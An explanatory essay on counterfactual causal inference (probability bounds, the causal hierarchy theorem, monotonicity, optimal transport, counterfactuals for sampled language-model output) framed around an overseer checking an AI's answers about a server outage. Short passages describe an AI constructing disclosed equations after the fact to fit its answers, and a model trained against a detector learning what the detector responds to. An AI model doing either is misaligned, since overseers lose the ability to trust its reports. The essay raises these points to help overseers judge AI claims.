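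This works because the patients know something about themselves that the researchers don't. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states Tian and Pearl's bounds under the assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome. The argument above doesn't need that assumption, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes the bounds as assuming nothing about causal structure beyond consistency with the data.

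### How often experiments leave something open

The trial alone can only narrow the share of patients who recover only if treated to a range, whose width is the smallest of the two recovery rates and the two failure rates. In the 70/20 trial, these rates are 70, 20, 30 and 80 percent, so the range is 20 percentage points wide. In the 50/50 trial, all four are 50 percent, and the range runs from 0 percent in the no-effect model to 50 percent in the help-and-harm model. The width is zero only if everyone or no one recovers in at least one arm.

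Each possible trial corresponds to a point in a square whose axes are the treated and untreated recovery rates. The trials that settle the question lie on the edges of the square, which have no area.

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues extends this picture to any finite number of variables. They say that the counterfactual layer of a model *collapses* to the layer of interventions if every model with the same variables and the same results in all possible experiments also gives the same counterfactual probabilities. They prove that the layers almost never collapse, in a precise sense. They represent each model by the list of probabilities it gives to all combinations of counterfactual claims, and treat models with the same list as one. These lists form a region in a finite-dimensional space. Those for which any layer collapses have Lebesgue measure zero, so if one picked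 a model at random, using any smooth probability distribution over the region, the chance of a collapse would be zero.

The proof alters a model without changing the result of any experiment. For example, the no-effect model can be altered so that the treatment helps 1 percent of all patients, drawn from those who always recovered or those who never did, and harms another 1 percent, drawn from the other group. Each arm's recovery rate stays at 50 percent, but 1 percent of the patients now recover only if treated. Bareinboim and colleagues show that nearly every model can be altered in a similar way. Their result for observation and intervention is stronger because it has no exceptions: for any model, some other model fits the same observations but predicts a different result for some experiment.

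The theorem allows experiments to settle some counterfactuals, because a collapse occurs only when they settle all of them. Exceptions have probability zero when models are drawn at random, but engineers don't build systems that way, so exceptions need not be rare in practice. A model whose variables take the same values in every context is an exception, and software can come close. If servers with the change always run out of memory and servers without it never do, the experimental result lies at a corner of the square, and only one counterfactual answer fits.

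Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention the criticism that results about measure depend on which measure one picks. Their own version of the theorem concerns what experiments can verify. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests, using more and more data, keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit at every stage when it is false, and accepts it with probability approaching 1 when it is true. To make verification as easy as possible, they let the researcher see a result from every conceivable experiment at each step.

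They prove that the experimental results that would settle every counterfactual form a "meager" set, which is a union of countably many sets so full of holes that none fills even a small region. A meager set contains no verifiable hypothesis except the trivial one that nothing satisfies. So any assumption strong enough to yield all counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones cannot be verified by experiment. Knowing the time order of the variables does not change this.

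Suppose the engineers run 1,000 tests on servers without the change, under conditions drawn at random from normal operation, and no server goes down. They can be fairly confident that the failure rate without the change is below 0.3 percent, because a rate that high would produce no failures only 5 percent of the time. If the rate is that low and servers with the change always go down, then at least 99.7 percent of those servers would have stayed up without it. The tests don't verify that the rate is exactly zero, since a rate of 0.1 percent would produce the same record more than a third of the time. But the range is narrow near an edge of the square, so it matters little that the engineers haven't verified that they are exactly on the edge.

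A more serious problem is that conditions in the tests may have differed from those that afternoon. If a leak takes days to use up the memory, tests on freshly started servers will not reveal it. A thousand clean tests would then show only how fresh servers behave, and the leak model would still fit that afternoon's logs as well as it did before.

### Counterfactuals that experiments can test

Experiments can answer some questions about what would have happened. One is how many of the earlier patients who chose for themselves and declined the treatment would have recovered with it. According to the trial, 70 in 100 patients would recover if everyone were treated. By composition, these include the 60 who took the treatment and recovered. The other 10 must come from the 30 who declined, so a third of the decliners would have recovered with the treatment. Two thirds of them recovered without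 it, so as a group they did better by declining.

Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, call this subtraction a simple algebraic trick and point out that it works whatever the causal structure, as long as there are only two treatments. With three, subtracting gives only the total for two groups of patients, not the figure for each. They count a counterfactual as testable if experiments determine its probability, given a causal diagram that one already accepts. Besides the usual arrows between variables, such a diagram has double-headed arrows for hidden common influences. Their method for deciding which counterfactuals are testable goes roughly as follows:

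1. Draw one copy of the diagram for each situation in the question, such as the actual one and the one without treatment. All the copies share the same background conditions.
2. Merge copies of a variable that must have the same value, because they have the same equation and the same inputs.
3. Divide the result into groups of variables connected by hidden influences, and look for an experiment that measures each group.
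4. If measuring a group would require one variable to have two different values at once, the counterfactual is not testable.

The share of patients who recover only if treated fails at step 4. A patient's recovery with the treatment and recovery without it depend on the same hidden traits, so the two outcomes belong to one group. Measuring them together would require the patient to be both treated and untreated.

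Experiments can answer the counterfactual question in a simplified form of Shpitser and Pearl's own example. Suppose a drug affects recovery only through blood pressure, and hidden traits influence both the dose patients choose and whether they recover, but not their blood pressure. Researchers want to know how many patients who chose a low dose would have recovered on a high one. In one experiment, they give people the high dose and record their blood pressure. In another, they let patients choose their dose but set their blood pressure directly, then record how many of the low-dose patients recover at each pressure. Combining the two results gives the answer, even if there are many possible doses.

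The answer depends on the diagram being right. If the drug also works in some other way, the combined figure can be wrong even when both experiments go perfectly. The three rules in Correa and Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (2024) make this dependence easier to see. They are enough to derive every counterfactual probability that a diagram and the data determine, and they use three kinds of constraint: consistency, which is the probabilistic form of composition; exclusion, which removes interventions that have no path to the outcome; and independence between background conditions. Consistency holds in every causal model, whereas exclusion and independence depend on which arrows the diagram omits. Halpern's axioms could in principle produce the same derivations, but as Shpitser and Pearl observe, they come with no procedure that is sure to finish in a reasonable time.

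Counterfactual cases can sometimes be sampled directly, so that their probability need not be calculated from several experiments. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) call a counterfactual distribution realizable if some physical procedure can sample from it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes counterfactual randomization, which makes this possible in more cases than one might expect. The experimenter leaves a variable alone but changes the value that reaches one of the mechanisms depending on it.

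For example, two programs on a server might read the same configuration file, one to manage memory and one to write logs. An engineer could insert a component that passes the previous configuration to the memory manager while the logger still reads the new one. A single run then shows how memory would behave without the configuration change and how the logs look with it. No such component can show memory behavior both with and without the change in a single run, because that would require two versions of the same variable. If every such operation is available, a distribution is realizable unless it requires two versions of some variable, or of something that variable depends on, for the same case.

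Decliners pass this test too. Researchers can ask patients which option they would choose, write down the reply and then assign the treatment by coin flip. But nobody can sample the patients who recover only if treated, because each patient has one recovery or none. (A program that restarts from a saved state under identical conditions is different, because one can run it both ways.)

### Certificates for systems that can run again

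For systems of that kind, experiments can do much more. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick et al., 2026) describes a procedure that starts with candidates that all fit what happened, each consisting of a causal model and a context. It repeatedly chooses an intervention for which some candidates predict different results, performs it on the real system and discards every candidate whose prediction was wrong. It stops when no permitted intervention below a chosen cost would separate the remaining candidates.

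If the true model and context were among the candidates at the start, they are still there at the end. The remaining candidates all agree on interventions below the cost limit, so in that case they also agree with the truth about those interventions, including ones that nobody carried out. This certifies their answers within the cost limit, and one can check the stopping condition without knowing the truth.

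Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on neural networks that classify pictures of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the network has to determine whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training pictures, digits of 5 or more were reddish and smaller ones greenish, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers changed a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based ones in 26 percent of cases, a discrepancy that more pictures with the original colour pattern would not have revealed.

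The procedure identified what each network relied on, using an average of 13.6 edits per picture. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the truth was among the candidates.

Three further networks contained a hidden route that bypassed an internal component on which every candidate relied. When the procedure could set that component directly and had the highest cost limit, 97 percent of runs ended with a false certificate. The procedure gave no warning because it only tries interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ, and here the predictions were all wrong in the same way. Twenty random interventions afterwards exposed 69 percent of the false certificates.

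So the overseer would need a list of candidates that includes the truth and a way to intervene in the original case, and the outage provides neither. The researchers could intervene by showing a network the same picture with one digit changed, but the engineers can't restore the servers to their state that afternoon unless somebody saved it.

### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that if neither observation nor experiment can settle a counterfactual, one may doubt that anyone should use it. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) summarizes his reasoning, nobody can observe the same patient's treated and untreated outcomes together, so writing them down as a pair is metaphysics. Dawid called the table listing both outcomes for every patient a "metaphysical array".

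Dawid accepts causal questions about decisions. A doctor deciding whether to treat the next patient needs a forecast for each option, and a trial supplies both. The no-effect model and the help-and-harm model give the same forecasts, so the doctor can ignore the difference between them. An analyst who tells a recovered patient that the treatment certainly caused the recovery has chosen the help-and-harm model without evidence. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid complains that people who think they have found an answer this way are "getting out some arbitrary assumptions" that they put in.

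*A First Course in Causal Inference* replies that Dawid is right about the joint distribution of the two outcomes but wrong about each outcome separately. A trial can measure how many patients would recover with the treatment and how many without it. It can therefore refute some consequences of a table of both outcomes, even if no trial can refute others. The bounds strengthen this reply because they make some claims about the pair refutable too. For example, the 70/20 trial rules out the claim that just 30 percent of patients would recover only if treated.

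The bounds assume that each patient has a definite outcome under each option, which is disputed. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces the dispute to Pearl's view that one can always make a probabilistic causal model deterministic by adding unobserved variables. Dawid denies that this is always meaningful. If recovery is partly a matter of pure chance, there may be no fact about how an untreated patient would have fared with the treatment, and so no four types to count. Beckers, and separately Galhotra and Halpern (2024), have since defined probabilities for counterfactuals directly in probabilistic models. Their definitions don't require hidden determinism, but they also don't provide a way to test counterfactual claims that were previously untestable.

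Bareinboim and colleagues, who list Dawid among the sceptics, hold that once we accept that a causal model can represent some part of the world, its counterfactual quantities exist whether or not anyone can measure them. This answers the charge that counterfactuals are meaningless, but not the practical charge that people report their own assumptions as findings. The hierarchy theorem supports Dawid on the practical charge. An AI that has seen only the 70/20 trial and puts the chance at exactly 85 percent has added an assumption that is not in the trial data.

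Courts and engineers can hardly give up counterfactual questions altogether. Dawid himself admits in the interview that he has not been able to escape them, "which annoys me".

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) accommodates his complaint by dividing a causal model into a part that experiments can typically test and a part that they can't, and treating the untestable part openly as the analyst's choice. For the 50/50 trial, the testable part is the recovery rate in each arm. The analyst chooses how to pair the outcomes, and can switch from the no-effect pairing to the help-and-harm pairing without changing any prediction about a trial. If an AI reported its answers in this form, the overseer could see which part came from the data and ask for the reason behind the rest.

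## Which added assumptions fix a single answer, and can they be tested?

A quantity is identified if all models that fit the data and the stated assumptions give it the same value. Every competing model obeys the axioms, so identifying a quantity requires more data or an assumption that some causal models violate. Even the bounds from the 70/20 trial relied on such an assumption, namely that treatment was randomly assigned.

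### A known causal graph

The assumptions of a causal graph, or causal diagram, are the arrows it leaves out. In the outage case, 16 models with the order X, Y, Z fit the logs. Suppose the overseer also assumes that the change can bring the service down only through memory, so that no arrow runs directly from X to Z. The equation for Z then has two entries instead of four, and the logs settle one of them. The other entry and Y[X=0] remain open, which leaves four models. These include both the correct model and the leak model, so the graph rules out 12 models but doesn't settle the overseer's question. An arrow from the change to memory means only that the change can affect memory in some context, and the dispute is about whether it did that afternoon.

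Graphs do identify some counterfactuals, such as the share of low-dose patients who would have recovered on a high dose. How far anyone can test a graph depends on how much one reads into it. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, use the example of a diet that influences both body mass and cholesterol, with no arrow between those two. One can take the missing arrow in three ways:

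- As a claim about records, it means that among people on the same diet, body mass carries no information about cholesterol. A survey can refute this.
- As a claim about experiments, it also means that changing someone's body mass while fixing their diet leaves cholesterol as it was. An experiment can refute this.
- As a claim about counterfactuals, it also means that the pair of body masses a person would have on the two diets is independent of the pair of cholesterol levels. Nobody can be on both diets at once, so no experiment samples these pairs.

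Yang and Bareinboim show that this trade-off is general. Reading stronger assumptions into a graph lets researchers answer more questions, but makes the assumptions harder to refute. They also define two intermediate kinds of graphical model, which include assumptions about counterfactuals only where experiments can sample them.

### Monotonicity

In a trial, monotonicity is the assumption that the treatment harms nobody, meaning that no patient would recover without it but fail to recover with it. In the 70/20 trial, the share of such patients was 20 − *a* percent, where *a* is the percentage who recover either way. If that share is zero, *a* is 20, and the share who recover only if treated is 70 − 20 = 50 percent, rather than anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. Of the treated patients who recovered, 50/70, or about 71 percent, would not have recovered without the treatment.

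For each patient in that group, 71 percent is still only a probability. Monotonicity gives definite answers for two other groups. An untreated patient who recovered would also have recovered with the treatment, and a treated patient who did not recover would not have recovered without it.

Someone who finds it too strong to assume that the treatment harms nobody can make a weaker assumption. If the treatment harms *h* percent of patients, then 50 + *h* percent recover only if treated. The trial alone shows that *h* is at most 20, which gives a range from 50 to 70 percent. An overseer who assumes that *h* is at most 5 can narrow the range to between 50 and 55 percent.

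Data can refute monotonicity. A trial would do so if fewer patients recovered with the treatment than without it, either overall or in some subgroup such as patients over 60. Records from outside the trial can also refute it, as those in the previous section do. When patients chose for themselves, 80 in 100 recovered. If the treatment harmed nobody, treating all 100 would have kept those 80 recoveries, but the trial showed that only 70 would recover. The treatment therefore harms at least 10 in 100, and the figure of 50 percent is wrong for this population, though an analyst could not have known this from the trial alone.

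If 65 in 100 patients had recovered when choosing their own treatment, the records would have been compatible with monotonicity but would not have confirmed it, because a model in which the treatment harms 20 in 100 fits the trial and those records equally well. Data come close to confirming monotonicity only near the edge of the square of possible trials. For example, if hardly any untreated patients recover, the treatment can prevent hardly any recoveries.

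Economists have the same difficulty with a related assumption. In studies where an outside influence, such as an invitation, changes who takes a treatment, monotonicity means that everyone it affects changes in the same direction. Edwards, Fiorini and colleagues (2013), in *Is Monotonicity in an IV and RD Design Testable?*, answer the question in their title with "No, but you can still check on it". VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, use monotonicity as a premise in a test for hidden confounding. If such a test fails, at least one of its premises is false, but not necessarily monotonicity.

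Assuming monotonicity would not have ruled out the leak model of the outage. The change does not protect the memory in either the leak model or the correct one, so both satisfy monotonicity.

### Invertible mechanisms

When the outcome is a quantity rather than a yes or no, researchers often assume that the mechanism is invertible, meaning that one can work out the background conditions (usually called noise) from the outcome and its causes. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) shows that, if the mechanism is also known, the counterfactual can be calculated from observed values. Suppose servers need 10 gigabytes of memory on average with the change and 5 without it, and one server needed 14.

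- If the noise adds to the average, this server's noise was 4, and without the change it would have needed 5 + 4 = 9 gigabytes.
- If the noise multiplies the average, this server's noise was 1.4, and it would have needed 5 × 1.4 = 7.

With 8 gigabytes installed, memory would have run out anyway under the additive equation but not under the multiplicative one. The engineers can check which equation fits better by comparing how widely memory use varies with and without the change. Without the change, it varies as widely as with it if the noise adds, but only half as widely if the noise multiplies.

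Miller and colleagues trained small language models on synthetic data generated by equations with additive noise. Given several examples and a question about one of them, the models learned to infer that example's noise and use it in the counterfactual. With enough examples, the best models made almost no avoidable error. The researchers had written the equations, so they knew the true counterfactuals and could train the models on them. An AI reasoning about a real outage has not been trained on the true counterfactuals for that outage.

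Invertibility alone does not identify counterfactuals. We can solve for U in both the no-effect model and the help-and-harm model of the 50/50 trial, yet the two models give opposite answers about every patient.

An example in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* shows the same problem for continuous quantities. An outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under setting 0, and anywhere between 1 and 2 under setting 1. We observe 0.8 under setting 0 and ask what the outcome would have been under setting 1. If the outcome is the setting plus noise, the noise was 0.8 and the answer is 1.8. If the outcome equals the noise U under setting 0 but 2 − U under setting 1, the answer is 1.2. Both mechanisms are invertible and fit all the data, but only the first preserves rank. The observed 0.8 is higher than 80 percent of outcomes under setting 0. Under setting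 1, 1.8 is also higher than 80 percent of outcomes, while 1.2 is higher than only 20 percent. Assuming that every case keeps its rank therefore identifies the answer as 1.8.

The 50 percent answer in the 70/20 trial comes from the same idea. Suppose each patient has a hidden score between 0 and 100, and recovers with treatment if the score is below 70 and without treatment if it is below 20. Then patients with scores from 20 to 70 recover only if treated, and nobody recovers only if untreated.

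### Optimal transport

Ranks are harder to define for several quantities at once. Suppose we plot each server's memory use against its response time. With the previous configuration, the servers evenly fill a disc, and with the change they evenly fill a disc of the same size further to the right. The change might slide every server straight across, or it might also rotate the disc by a quarter turn, so that a server at the top ends up at the side. Both mechanisms are invertible and produce the same two discs, and the same is true for a rotation by any other angle. In one dimension, a continuous invertible mechanism can only keep or reverse the order of the noise, but points in a plane have no such order, so invertibility leaves infinitely many candidates.

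The paper's solution is to choose among them by cost. Optimal transport is the study of how to move one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, where the cost here is the squared distance that each point travels. For the two discs, sliding straight across is cheapest, because any turn adds movement. A theorem that Yann Brenier published in 1991 guarantees that, under fairly general conditions, there is exactly one cheapest map T, apart from differences with probability zero, and that it is the gradient of a convex function. Such a map is monotone in the sense that

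(T(u₁) − T(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

for any two points u₁ and u₂. In one dimension this means that T never reverses the order of two points. In the plane the inequality would not be enough by itself, since a turn of 30 degrees satisfies it too. The requirement of least cost is what excludes every turn.

The identification theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The causal graph is known, and the noise is independent of the outcome's causes.
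- The noise has as many dimensions as the outcome and is uniform on a cube.
- For each setting of the causes, the outcomes have a density, bounded above and away from zero, on a bounded convex region.
- For each setting of the causes, the mechanism is the cheapest map from the noise to the outcomes.

The method answers a counterfactual question by running the map for the actual setting backward, from the observed outcome to the noise, and then running the map for the other setting forward from that noise. "Dynamic" means that each map is computed as a gradual flow, which a neural network can learn and run in either direction. The paper proves that the combined map is also monotone, but only under a measure of direction that varies from point to point. The map needs to meet a further condition to be monotone in the ordinary sense.

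No data on the outcomes can confirm the fourth assumption, because a mechanism that includes a rotation produces the same discs in every experiment. With several quantities, the answer can also depend on the shape of the noise, although the paper treats the uniform cube as a choice made without loss of generality. Take an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1 lying flat, and the same ellipse tilted by 45 degrees, both centred on the origin and evenly filled. If the noise fills a round disc, the least-cost maps from the noise to the two ellipses match the tip of the flat one, at (2, 0), with (1.5, 0.5) on the tilted one. If the noise fills the flat ellipse, they match the tip with about (1.55, 0.66). The analyst therefore has to justify the shape of the noise as well as the principle of least cost.

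The paper tests the method on a simulation with known counterfactuals, where the task is to draw a whole ellipse from a single point on it. The average error was 0.76 percent with optimal transport, 2.3 percent for an otherwise similar flow without it, and 607 percent for an earlier method. The simulated mechanism multiplies each coordinate by a positive number without rotating anything, which is the kind of mechanism the method favours. The result shows that the method can find the right map when the true mechanism involves no rotation.

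Extra measurements can sometimes replace the assumption of least cost. Suppose the engineers know which of several sites each server belongs to, and the servers from one site cluster at the top of the disc under the previous configuration. If the change also turned the disc, that cluster would appear at the side. The paper builds on an earlier theorem by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues. Under that theorem, invertibility is enough to fix a single answer if a variable such as the site shifts the noise in sufficiently varied ways and the noise is independent of the causes within each value of that variable. With two quantities, this takes at least three sites. The site must also affect the outcomes only through the noise and the listed causes, which is a new assumption about the graph.

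### Rerunning an AI system

An overseer may also want to know about the AI's own output, such as whether it would still have recommended a loan if the application had come from a different town. The overseer can change the prompt and run the system again. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, notes that everyone accepts the rerun as the answer when the output is deterministic. A language model is at least approximately deterministic when its "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, is zero. The output is then a function of the prompt, and rerunning the same model with all other settings unchanged evaluates that function at the altered prompt.

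An overseer can use such reruns to check an AI's claims about itself by asking the AI how it would have answered the altered prompt and comparing its reply with the rerun. Beckers cites a 2025 study by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar that took this approach and found that language models still did rather poorly.

Most deployed systems compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then draw one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the AI says "yes" with probability 60 percent on the real prompt and 50 percent on the altered one, and it said "yes" to the real prompt. Would it have said "yes" to the altered prompt? Let *s* be the percentage of random draws that give "yes" on both prompts.

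| Result of the draw | Share (percent) | Smallest *s* | Largest *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on both prompts | *s* | 10 | 50 |
| "Yes" only on the real prompt | 60 − *s* | 50 | 10 |
| "Yes" only on the altered prompt | 50 − *s* | 40 | 0 |
| "No" on both prompts | *s* − 10 | 0 | 40 |

The chance that an actual "yes" would have stayed "yes" is *s*/60, which can be anywhere from 17 to 83 percent. The problem has the same form as the trial, with the two prompts as the two arms, so running both prompts a million times would not narrow this range. Beckers uses the same four types to show that the range can extend from 0 to 100 percent, as it does when the probabilities are 40 and 50 percent.

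The answer depends on how the noise carries over from one prompt to the other. A fresh draw for the altered prompt gives 50 percent. Reusing the original random number gives a result that depends on the sampling program. A common method lists the tokens in a fixed order, assigns each an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its probability, and picks the token whose interval contains the random number. With only "yes" and "no", this gives 83 percent. Now suppose the altered prompt gives "yes" and "unsure" 50 percent each and "no" zero, and that "unsure" had zero probability on the real prompt. If the list runs "yes", "no", "unsure", the answer is still 83 percent. If it runs "unsure", "yes", "no", a "yes" on the real prompt means a number below 0.6 and a "yes" on the altered prompt means one above 0.5, so the answer falls to 17 percent. The order of the vocabulary is unrelated to the prompt's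 meaning, but changing it moves the answer from one end of the range to the other.

### Gumbel noise and Beckers's objection

Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this dependence on order with a different sampler. For each token, it draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then selects the token with the largest total, so each token is selected with exactly its original probability. To generate a counterfactual, the sampler reuses the same Gumbel numbers with the altered prompt's probabilities. In the yes/no case this gives 83 percent, and an actual "no" would certainly have stayed "no". In the version with "unsure", it gives 62.5 percent whatever the order of the vocabulary.

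If nobody recorded the noise, one can draw Gumbel numbers compatible with the observed text, which Ravfogel and colleagues call hindsight sampling. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this to student writing and uses the recovered noise to adjust how closely a new text resembles the original. This is useful for producing variants of an essay, but less useful as evidence of what a student would have written, because the user sets the degree of resemblance.

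The Gumbel methods build in a property called counterfactual stability. It allows the output to switch to a different one only if the change of prompt multiplies that output's probability by a larger factor than the actual output's. Beckers objects that this is a preference for outputs close to the actual one, not a general account of what would have happened. The preference suits some purposes, but it works against someone looking for a small change of prompt that would have led to a very different output. Gumbel noise also adds constraints that stability does not require. In one of Beckers's examples, the altered prompt gives two outputs probabilities of 40 and 60 percent, and stability excludes neither, but the Gumbel method changes the probabilities to 35 and 65 percent. In his view, nothing in the observed output justifies the shift. The methods also assume that replacing a model's sampler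 leaves it the same model.

Beckers instead treats the sampling as truly random, with no hidden noise to carry over. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so once the prompt changes, the actual output carries no information about what the new prompt would have produced. He proves that the counterfactual probabilities then equal those of an ordinary rerun, here 50 percent, so anyone who can query the model can estimate them.

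He also proposes adding stability without Gumbel noise, by excluding the forbidden outputs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the yes/no case, an actual "yes" would then stay "yes" with probability 50 percent, and an actual "no" would always stay "no". Over many runs, the altered prompt would give "yes" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of cases, but running that prompt gives "yes" in 50 percent. No causal model in which the noise is independent of the prompt can produce both figures.

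The plain rerun has no such problem, but it shows how the system behaves in general. Real samplers use pseudo-random numbers, which a program computes from a starting value called a seed. If the seed counts as part of the context, as the timing of processes did in the outage, then the question about a particular run has a definite answer, which we can find by replaying the altered prompt with the same seed and sampler. Beckers finds this reading too literal to be useful. If the program takes its seed from the clock, the answer to "what if the prompt had been different?" may change when we also suppose that it was Wednesday. That is a good reason to use rerun rates when judging whether a system treats towns differently. An investigator who has to explain one decision may still want the literal answer, but can get it only if the operator stored the seed or the noise at the time.

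### What a source can disclose

The overseer can ask any source of counterfactual answers for the model behind them, the assumptions the data do not support, and the range of answers possible without those assumptions.

| Question | Answer | Added assumption | Range without it | What could refute the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a treated patient who recovered need the treatment? (70/20 trial only) | 71 percent | The treatment harms nobody | 71 to 100 percent | More recoveries when patients choose than when all are treated |
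| What would 0.8 have been under setting 1? | 1.8 | Each case keeps its rank | 1 to 2 | Nothing in the outcomes under either setting |
| Would "yes" have stayed "yes"? | 83 percent | Gumbel noise carries over | 17 to 83 percent | A record showing that the system used another sampler |
| Would the outage have happened without the change? | Yes | A leak was exhausting the memory | Yes or no | Monitoring records that show no leak |

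Sources have a reason to leave such columns out. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* quotes Pearl and Bareinboim's remark that assumptions are "self-destructive in their honesty", because stating them invites criticism. The overseer can check some of the disclosure without trusting the source, since anyone can solve the disclosed equations to see whether they give the stated answers, and a second analyst can recompute the range from the same data. It is harder to establish whether the AI used those equations, because it could have constructed them afterwards to fit its answers.

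The added assumption still needs its own evidence, but if the AI discloses it, the engineers know what to check. For example, if the AI blames a memory leak, the monitoring records should show memory use rising for days before the team deployed the change.

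## How much evidence is a passed check?

Suppose that the AI discloses nothing and nobody kept the monitoring records. The overseer then has only a set of answers that passed the check. Bayes' rule says how far the pass should raise the overseer's confidence. It needs the probability that the whole answer set was true before the check, how often true sets pass, and how often false sets pass. True sets always pass if a recursive model correctly describes the case, because the axioms are sound. Writing *f* for the share of false sets that pass, we get

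P(true given a pass) = prior / (prior + (1 − prior) × *f*)

Suppose half of 200 answer sets are true, and *f*, the share of false sets that pass, is 10 percent. All 100 true sets pass, along with 10 false ones, so a set that passes is true with probability 100/110, or 91 percent. If every false set passes, the probability is 100/200, the same as before the check, so the overseer learns nothing from it.

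| Share of false sets that pass | Starting from 20 percent | Starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 96 percent | 99 percent |
| 10 percent | 71 percent | 91 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| 100 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |

The axioms alone do not determine *f*, because *f* depends on how the source goes wrong. An AI that always calculates from one causal model passes every time, even if the model is wrong, so its *f* is 100 percent.

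At the other extreme is an AI that flips a coin for each of the 27 open questions about the outage. Only 61 of its 134,217,728 possible answer sets are coherent and fit the logs, so *f* is less than one in two million. A pass is then very strong evidence, but the prior is so low that the chance that all 27 guesses are right rises only from 1 in 134 million to 1 in 61. A pass can even make the most important answer less likely to be right. The AI had an even chance of correctly saying that there would have been no outage without the change, but only 18 of the 61 passing sets give this answer, so a pass lowers that chance to 30 percent.

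Most sources will make both careless errors and consistent ones. Suppose that 60 percent of an AI's false answer sets contain a careless contradiction and 40 percent come from consistent use of a wrong model. The overseer can catch all of the first kind by asking enough questions, which lowers *f*, the share of false sets that pass, to 40 percent. With an even prior, a pass then raises the probability that the answers are true to 71 percent, and further questions cannot raise it more. To reach 91 percent, nine out of ten false sets would have to contradict themselves.

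For the same reason, the overseer can't count a second round of questions as fresh evidence. If false sets had an independent 10 percent chance of passing each round, two passes would raise the probability that the answers are true to 99 percent. But if the false sets that passed the first round all came from wrong models, they will pass the second too, and the probability will stay at 91 percent.

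Estimating *f* requires cases where the true answers are known. Researchers have some, mostly from settings they built themselves or from questions with recorded answers.

### Scores for image models

In 2023, *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* turned three axioms into scores. The main experiment used handwritten digits that the researchers had coloured, so each picture had two attributes, digit and hue. For composition, they asked each model to give a picture the attributes it already had, then measured how far the result was from the original. For effectiveness, they checked whether a separately trained detector found the requested digit and hue. For reversibility, they changed an attribute, changed it back and measured the distance from the original again. This last test assumes that the mechanism is invertible.

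The researchers compared two kinds of image generator. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the picture into a code, and a decoder, which builds a new picture from the code and the requested attributes. A generative adversarial network is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. For comparison, they added two models that were bound to perform badly. One returns every picture unchanged. The other is an autoencoder without its encoder, so it produces a picture that has the requested attributes but doesn't depend on the original.

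| Model | Composition (distance) | Reversibility (distance) | Requested digit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the picture unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.50 percent |
| Autoencoder without encoder | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.08 percent |
| Autoencoder (the best of three on distance) | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.68 percent |
| Adversarial network | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.28 percent |

These figures are for changes of digit, in data where hue and digit were unrelated. The model that changes nothing fails only on effectiveness, like the useless image model earlier. Its score of 10.5 percent is about chance, since a digit chosen at random matches the one already there about one time in ten. The autoencoder without an encoder passes on effectiveness but fails on the other two scores. An overseer who used all three scores would reject both models.

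Repeating a test can reveal more than running it once. After ten rounds of asking the autoencoder in the third row to change nothing, the distance from the original picture had grown from 5.98 to 17.36. That is close to the 19.04 of the model that ignores the original, so little of the picture was left.

The scores also revealed a causal mistake. In another version of the data, each digit had its own typical hue. An autoencoder trained on these pictures tended to change the colour when asked to change only the digit, and its average hue error rose from 1.29 to 10.74 percentage points. The researchers could see this because they had made the data, so they could test every model on pictures where hue and digit varied independently. They trained the detectors on such pictures too. When they instead trained the detectors on data where the two attributes mostly went together, the digit detector's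 accuracy fell from 99.18 to 90.67 percent, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. The extra evidence came from the independent pictures, which someone with only the original data would not have had.

In tests on photographs of faces, improving one score worsened another. When a model kept all the information it had inferred about a face, a request for no change altered the picture by a distance of only 3.7, but the model was worse at adding or removing a smile (0.848 on a scale from 0 to 1). Keeping only part of the information raised the smile score to 0.933 but also raised the distance to 20.9. The axioms require both properties in full, so they don't determine which of two imperfect models is nearer the truth.

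De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues later used composition and effectiveness to evaluate models of digits, brain scans and chest X-rays in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023). When they asked for a different digit, the detector found it in 99.49 percent of images from one of their models, compared with 83.18 percent for an earlier method. They also fine-tuned the brain-scan model so that the detectors would measure the requested values in its counterfactuals. When they then asked for a change in ventricle volume, the error in that volume was about 1.8 millilitres, down from 3.9 before fine-tuning.

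The fine-tuning used the same detectors that later measured effectiveness. This may well have improved the pictures, but it also made passing the test weaker evidence. A model can satisfy a detector by getting the anatomy right or by learning what the detector responds to, and training rewards both. In Bayes' rule, training on a check therefore tends to raise *f*.

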